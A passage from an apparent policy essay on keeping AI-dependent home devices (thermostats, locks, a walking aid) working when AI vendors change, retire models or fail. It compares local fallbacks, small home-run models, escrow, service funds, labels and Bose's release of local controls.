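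While the model is available, it can write a weekly schedule based on the household's habits, which gives the device a better fallback than a factory setting. If the device supports the Matter smart-home standard, the household can also manage the schedule from another company's app. According to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.4 Enables More Capable Smart Homes*, the standard covers thermostat schedules and presets for vacations and absences.

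The walking stick cannot fully replace its model, but distance sensors and a simple program can still make the handle vibrate when something is in the way. The stick should also be long and sturdy enough to use as an ordinary cane. It should discard descriptions that arrive too late to be safe. It also needs a recording stored in the stick to announce that its vision system is off, because the service that normally produces its voice may have failed too.

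### Making the model replaceable

A maker can put a layer of its own software between the device and the AI vendor, so that it can change models without changing the device. *SmartIntent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a layer, built for research on home and building control. It sends every model the same instructions, the user's request and a list of devices with their current state and permitted commands. The model must return a list of commands, a message for the user, and whether the request needs clarification. Ordinary software then checks that each device exists and accepts the command and value, so a thermostat with a range of 16 to 30 degrees would never receive a command for 45.

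These checks do not make the models interchangeable. Wu and colleagues gave 13 models or adapted versions the same 2,000 requests. All returned the correct format more than 90% of the time, but they handled the choice of device correctly in only 45% to 87% of cases. A command can be in the correct format and still control the wrong lamp, so the maker has to compare the commands with known answers when it retests. The tests should include ambiguous requests and requests for devices the home does not have, where the model should ask the user instead of acting.

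Training that adapts a model to a product may not work on the model's replacement either. Wu and colleagues trained two small models on the same 1,000 examples. One model's score for choosing the device rose from 64% to 84%, while the other's fell from 63% to 55%.

A maker that keeps a second vendor's model tested and ready can switch within hours if the first vendor fails or suspends the maker's account. Each additional round of tests costs a maker of 500 thermostats $30 per device, at the engineering cost assumed earlier.

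### Local control through Matter and Home Assistant

Software that runs on the maker's server stops working if the maker shuts down. The Matter standard avoids this problem. Privacy Guides' *Connectivity Standards Alliance Releases Matter 1.6 and Product Security 1.1 Specifications* (2026) explains that devices supporting Matter can work together on the home network without internet access. Another brand's app or hub can then lock a door or set the temperature. Matter carries commands, but it does not interpret a remark such as "this room is cold".

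Home Assistant can restore some of a device's functions when its AI service changes or ends. Its built-in assistant recognizes a fixed list of commands without a language model and by default passes on only what it cannot understand, according to Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025). "Turn on the kitchen light" needs no AI, while "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" may go to whichever model the owner has chosen. Home Assistant's *Set up a fully local voice assistant* explains how to run the speech programs at home too.

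An owner who uses Home Assistant has to maintain a home computer. The owner also depends on the device's maker to leave the local interface open, as Futurehome's customers found.

### How well do small models run a home?

A household can also run the language model on its own computer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and no vendor can retire the downloaded copy. *On-Device LLMs for Home Assistant* (Birkmose, Reece and colleagues, 2025) tested two very small models on a simulated device with no graphics processor. *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) used an ordinary computer costing about £200 to £300. The table compares their results with those of the two studies above. Model size is the number of weights.

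| Study | Model size | Hardware | Correct results | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birkmose and colleagues | 0.5 and 1.5 billion | Four processor cores, 8 GB of memory | 84% and 86% of requests written by people | 6 and 11 seconds |
| Lim and colleagues | 3 billion | Low-cost computer, 16 GB of memory | 87% of direct commands | 10 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 billion | Small cluster, partly with gaming graphics cards | 84% for the device, 85% for the action | 1.6 seconds, or 3 with longer prompts |
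| Masood and colleagues | 4 billion | Workstation graphics card | 86%, or 85% with changed homes and wording | 0.17 seconds |

The percentages come from different tests and depend heavily on how hard each test was. Lim and colleagues used a home with 12 devices and only 30 direct commands. Masood and colleagues rebuilt AdaHome with another small model and tested it in homes that allowed about 140 actions each. They counted a request as correct only if every part of it was right, and the rebuilt version got only 31% of requests correct.

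Compressing a model to fit cheaper hardware can also make it less accurate in ways that are easy to miss. In the test by Birkmose and colleagues, heavy compression cut the smallest model's accuracy on artificial requests from 99% to 82%, but its replies still read fluently.

Small models work best with clear commands. *SCENIC* (2026) reports 99% accuracy on its own set of structured home commands, using a model with fewer than 200 million weights. The system by Masood and colleagues also handled 99% of requests correctly when they used the formal wording of the original test set. Its score fell to 89% for colloquial requests that still gave every detail, 70% for requests that stated only a goal, and 69% in unfamiliar homes.

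That system can at least avoid acting when its confidence is low. It chooses a room, a device and an action in turn, multiplies its confidence levels for the three choices, and does nothing if the product is below 0.27. For example, confidence levels of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 multiply to about 0.25, so it would not act.

A small model can sometimes outperform a larger remote one. The best small model adapted by Wu and colleagues selected devices more accurately than two much larger remote models from DeepSeek, which scored 75% and 77%. The comparison favored the small model because the researchers had trained it for the task and turned off the remote models' reasoning. A model with 27 billion weights still did better than the small model at correctly identifying what users meant, at 83% compared with 75%.

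The thermostat could therefore handle "set it to 21" and many remarks about comfort locally. Large models are still better for handling vague goals and unfamiliar homes, and probably for describing a street in detail. None of these four studies tested navigation for blind people, so they don't justify moving the walking stick's vision to a small model.

Running a model at home is also not necessarily cheaper. A suitable small computer costs €150 to €200, according to the forum post *Running a Local LLM on an Intel N150 Mini PC*, and a faster one needs a graphics card. Wu and colleagues used two computers with desktop graphics cards, which drew 51 and 54 watts while idle. At an assumed $0.17 per kilowatt-hour, leaving one idle all year would cost $75 to $81 in electricity, compared with $8 to $10 for their low-power computers. GPT-6 Luna costs the thermostat's maker $2.74 a year, so a household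 with one thermostat would pay more to avoid depending on the service. The extra cost is easier to justify if the computer serves many devices or is already running.

### Escrow of code and keys

Under an escrow agreement, a neutral company holds the maker's software and releases it if a stated event occurs, such as the maker's insolvency or the closure of the service. The deposit should include the server code, instructions for running it, and the signing keys that make devices accept an update. The agreement should also hand over control of the web addresses the devices contact. Without the keys and addresses, a new operator with all the code could still be unable to reach or update the devices.

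Escrow cannot preserve the vendor's model, because the maker has no copy to deposit. Depositing an API key would help little, since the vendor can close the account. The replaceable layer makes escrow more useful, because a new operator can connect the software to another model. Consumer Reports recommends writing server software that can move between cloud companies, and checking early whether the licenses for its components allow the maker to publish it. The organization has seen companies that bought device businesses end support because moving the software was too expensive.

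Someone also has to use the code held in escrow. OpenMoxie existed because Embodied's engineers chose to write and release it, and an escrow agreement would have made owners less dependent on their goodwill. But the maker has to pay to keep the deposit up to date, and untested code may not work when owners need it.

### How large would a service fund have to be?

Consumer Reports wants makers to estimate the cost of software, cloud services and engineering over a device's promised life, and to set that money aside in case of bankruptcy or sale. The table applies this idea to the thermostat. It uses the earlier prices for GPT-6 Luna, a $15,000 model change every 14 months, and an assumed $1 a year per thermostat for the maker's servers.

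| Cost per thermostat | 10,000 sold, five years | 10,000 sold, ten years | 500 sold, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | $13.69 | $27.38 | $27.38 |
| Changes of model | $6.00 | $12.00 | $240.00 |
| Servers | $5.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Total | $24.69 | $49.38 | $277.38 |

For the larger maker, a fund covering five years of service equals 10% of the $250 sale price, and one covering ten years equals 20%. The ten-year fund would hold about $494,000 at the start, and the maker could withdraw a share after each year of service. A ten-year fund for GPT-6.2 Sol would need $569.50 per thermostat. If Luna's price doubled on the first day, the larger maker's ten-year fund would run out before the ten years were over, so the fund needs a reserve or rules that allow a switch to a cheaper model.

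A shared fund or an insurance bond would require much less money up front, because it would pay out only when a maker failed. If one maker in five failed with half of the ten years still to pay for, the average cost would be about $5 per thermostat before administrative costs. Careful makers would subsidize reckless ones unless the fund charged riskier makers more. Several failures at once could also empty the fund, and such costs grew quickly in the British energy failures.

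A fund needs a named operator with access to the software in escrow. Money alone would not have saved Moxie, whose model was cheap to run. The fund should pay the operator directly so that the maker's other creditors cannot take the money.

A prepaid fund suits the walking stick less well. An hour a day of OpenAI's live voice model costs $5,475 over five years, which few buyers could pay in advance. The stick's maker would first have to find a cheaper way to run the service.

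### A price ceiling for the support period

A maker could also ask its vendor to cap the price for as long as the maker has promised to support the device. A cap is better than a fixed price because the cost of a given level of AI ability has been falling. The contract should describe the result the maker needs, such as a model that passes its test of household requests, so that the vendor can still retire old models. It should also reserve enough capacity for the devices, since the vendor could otherwise keep to the agreed price but restrict the service.

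Consumer Reports recommends that device makers have contracts with outside suppliers for any function they advertise. A small maker has little power to negotiate such a contract, and the supplier would probably charge for taking the risk. A price ceiling in the contract would also be worth little if the supplier became insolvent.

### Labels, notice and protected functions

The cheapest rule would require a label that states what works offline. The label on a thermostat's box might read: "Temperature control and schedules work without the internet. Voice control needs our service, included until December 2031." The label should separately state when security updates end. In a December 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 72% of Americans who own smart devices wanted makers to be required to disclose how long they will support the software. The state bills on support periods would have required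 something similar.

Six months' notice would give owners time to save settings, connect a device to another system or buy a replacement. If the AI vendor gives the maker less warning than that, the maker can promise six months only by keeping another model ready. Notice is least dependable when the maker becomes insolvent, because it may be unable to pay for another week of service.

A ban on removing core functions would address the maker's own decisions, such as Futurehome's lockout. The label and advertising at the time of sale should determine which functions are core, so the maker could not shorten the list later. The ban would need an exception for dangerous faults. It would work best for functions that run on the device, because it cannot make an insolvent company pay for a remote model.

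Some makers would respond by naming very few core functions. Buyers would at least see the short list before paying, and a regulator could set a minimum list for products such as locks and walking aids.

### Bose and the release of local controls

Another rule could require makers to release local controls when support ends. Bose did so voluntarily with SoundTouch, a range of connected speakers launched in 2013 at $399 to $1,500. In October 2025 it announced that the speakers would lose their cloud connection, app support and most wireless features in February 2026, according to It's FOSS's *Bose SoundTouch End of Life Gets Less Painful With Public API Release*. After customers objected, Bose published documentation for the speakers' API, postponed the shutdown to May 6, 2026, and updated its app to control the speakers over the home network.

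The functions that still work include Bluetooth, AirPlay, Spotify Connect, volume control and speaker grouping, according to Bose (2026). Owners lost Alexa voice commands, browsing of music services in the app, and reliable use of the preset buttons. Volunteers have since built replacements for some of the lost functions. SixBack, a small plug-in stick, imitates enough of Bose's cloud to make the six preset buttons work again.

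Bose says owners can still set up a speaker, but AfterTouch (2026), another volunteer replacement for the cloud, says first-time setup became impossible. Anyone who resets a speaker or buys one second-hand needs to set it up, so a rule on local controls should cover setup explicitly.

Bose's release suggests that publishing an API can keep a device useful after its cloud service closes if its main function is already local, like a speaker's amplifier. This would also work for the lock and the thermostat, but it could not give the walking stick a model to interpret pictures. Bose was also still in business and had time to prepare, while a maker that waits until it is insolvent may have nobody left to write the final update.

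### Which remedy helps with which change?

The table shows how each remedy would affect a device when its service changes in each of six ways. "Core" means the device keeps its core function if that function can run locally.

| Remedy | Price rise | Throttling | Changed model | Retired model | Account cut off | Insolvency | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local fallback | Core | Core | Core | Core | Core | Core | Maker |
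| Replaceable model | Yes | Yes | After testing | After testing | With a second vendor | Vendor's only | Maker |
| Model at home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If local control stays open | Owner |
| Escrow | No | No | No | No | No | Maker's, with an operator | Maker |
| Service fund | No | No | No | No | No | Maker's, with an operator | Maker |
| Price ceiling | Yes | If it reserves capacity | No | No | No | No | Maker, through the vendor's fee |
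| Offline label | Warns buyers | Warns buyers | Warns buyers | Warns buyers | Warns buyers | Warns buyers | Maker |
| Minimum notice | Gives time | Gives time | Gives time | Gives time | Rarely | Rarely | Maker and vendor |
| Ban on removing core functions | Core | Core | Core | Core | Core | Hard to enforce | Maker |
| Release of local controls | Core | Core | Core | Core | Core | If prepared in advance | Maker |

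Makers will pass much of the cost of these protections on to buyers. The local fallback is the best value because one design protects against all six changes. For the lock and the thermostat, it needs little more than software, since these devices already have the keypad, motor and temperature controls.

### Objections

**Unsupported devices are a security risk.** A device that stays online without updates can become what Consumer Reports' *The Last Hurrah* calls a zombie, which criminals can use to attack others. An open interface on a door lock could also help a burglar. These risks justify preparing for the shutdown rather than disabling the device. Consumer Reports asks makers to send a final update that fixes known flaws, and to tell owners how to take the device offline and what they will lose. It also suggests closing unused developer access. That could shut out the volunteers who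 keep old devices working, so a better design would keep this access closed until the owner presses a button on the device. Owners can also block a device from the internet and let only a home computer reach it. Owners who never read the maker's warning would still be at risk.

**Devices will cost more.** A five-year fund would add about $25 to the price of the thermostat, and Consumer Reports also wants makers to install at least twice the memory a device needs at launch, which would add to the cost. But the owner of a cheaper device may have to replace it early, and buyers cannot see that cost in the shop. A maker could still sell a thermostat with two years of AI for less, as long as it put the limit on the label and the heating controls kept working afterwards. Higher prices are a much stronger objection to requiring ten years of AI for every product.

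**Small makers cannot afford a ten-year fund.** For a maker that sells 500 thermostats, the fund costs more per thermostat than the device itself. The law could require a fund only where losing the model would remove a core function, which would exempt a thermostat with a good stored schedule. Consumer Reports likewise says the investment should depend on a product's expected lifespan, its cost and the resources it uses. The hardest case is a start-up that makes walking aids, because its customers need the protection most and the company can least afford to provide it. Insurers and charities that buy such aids could pay into a shared fund, since they may otherwise have to buy replacements when the maker fails.
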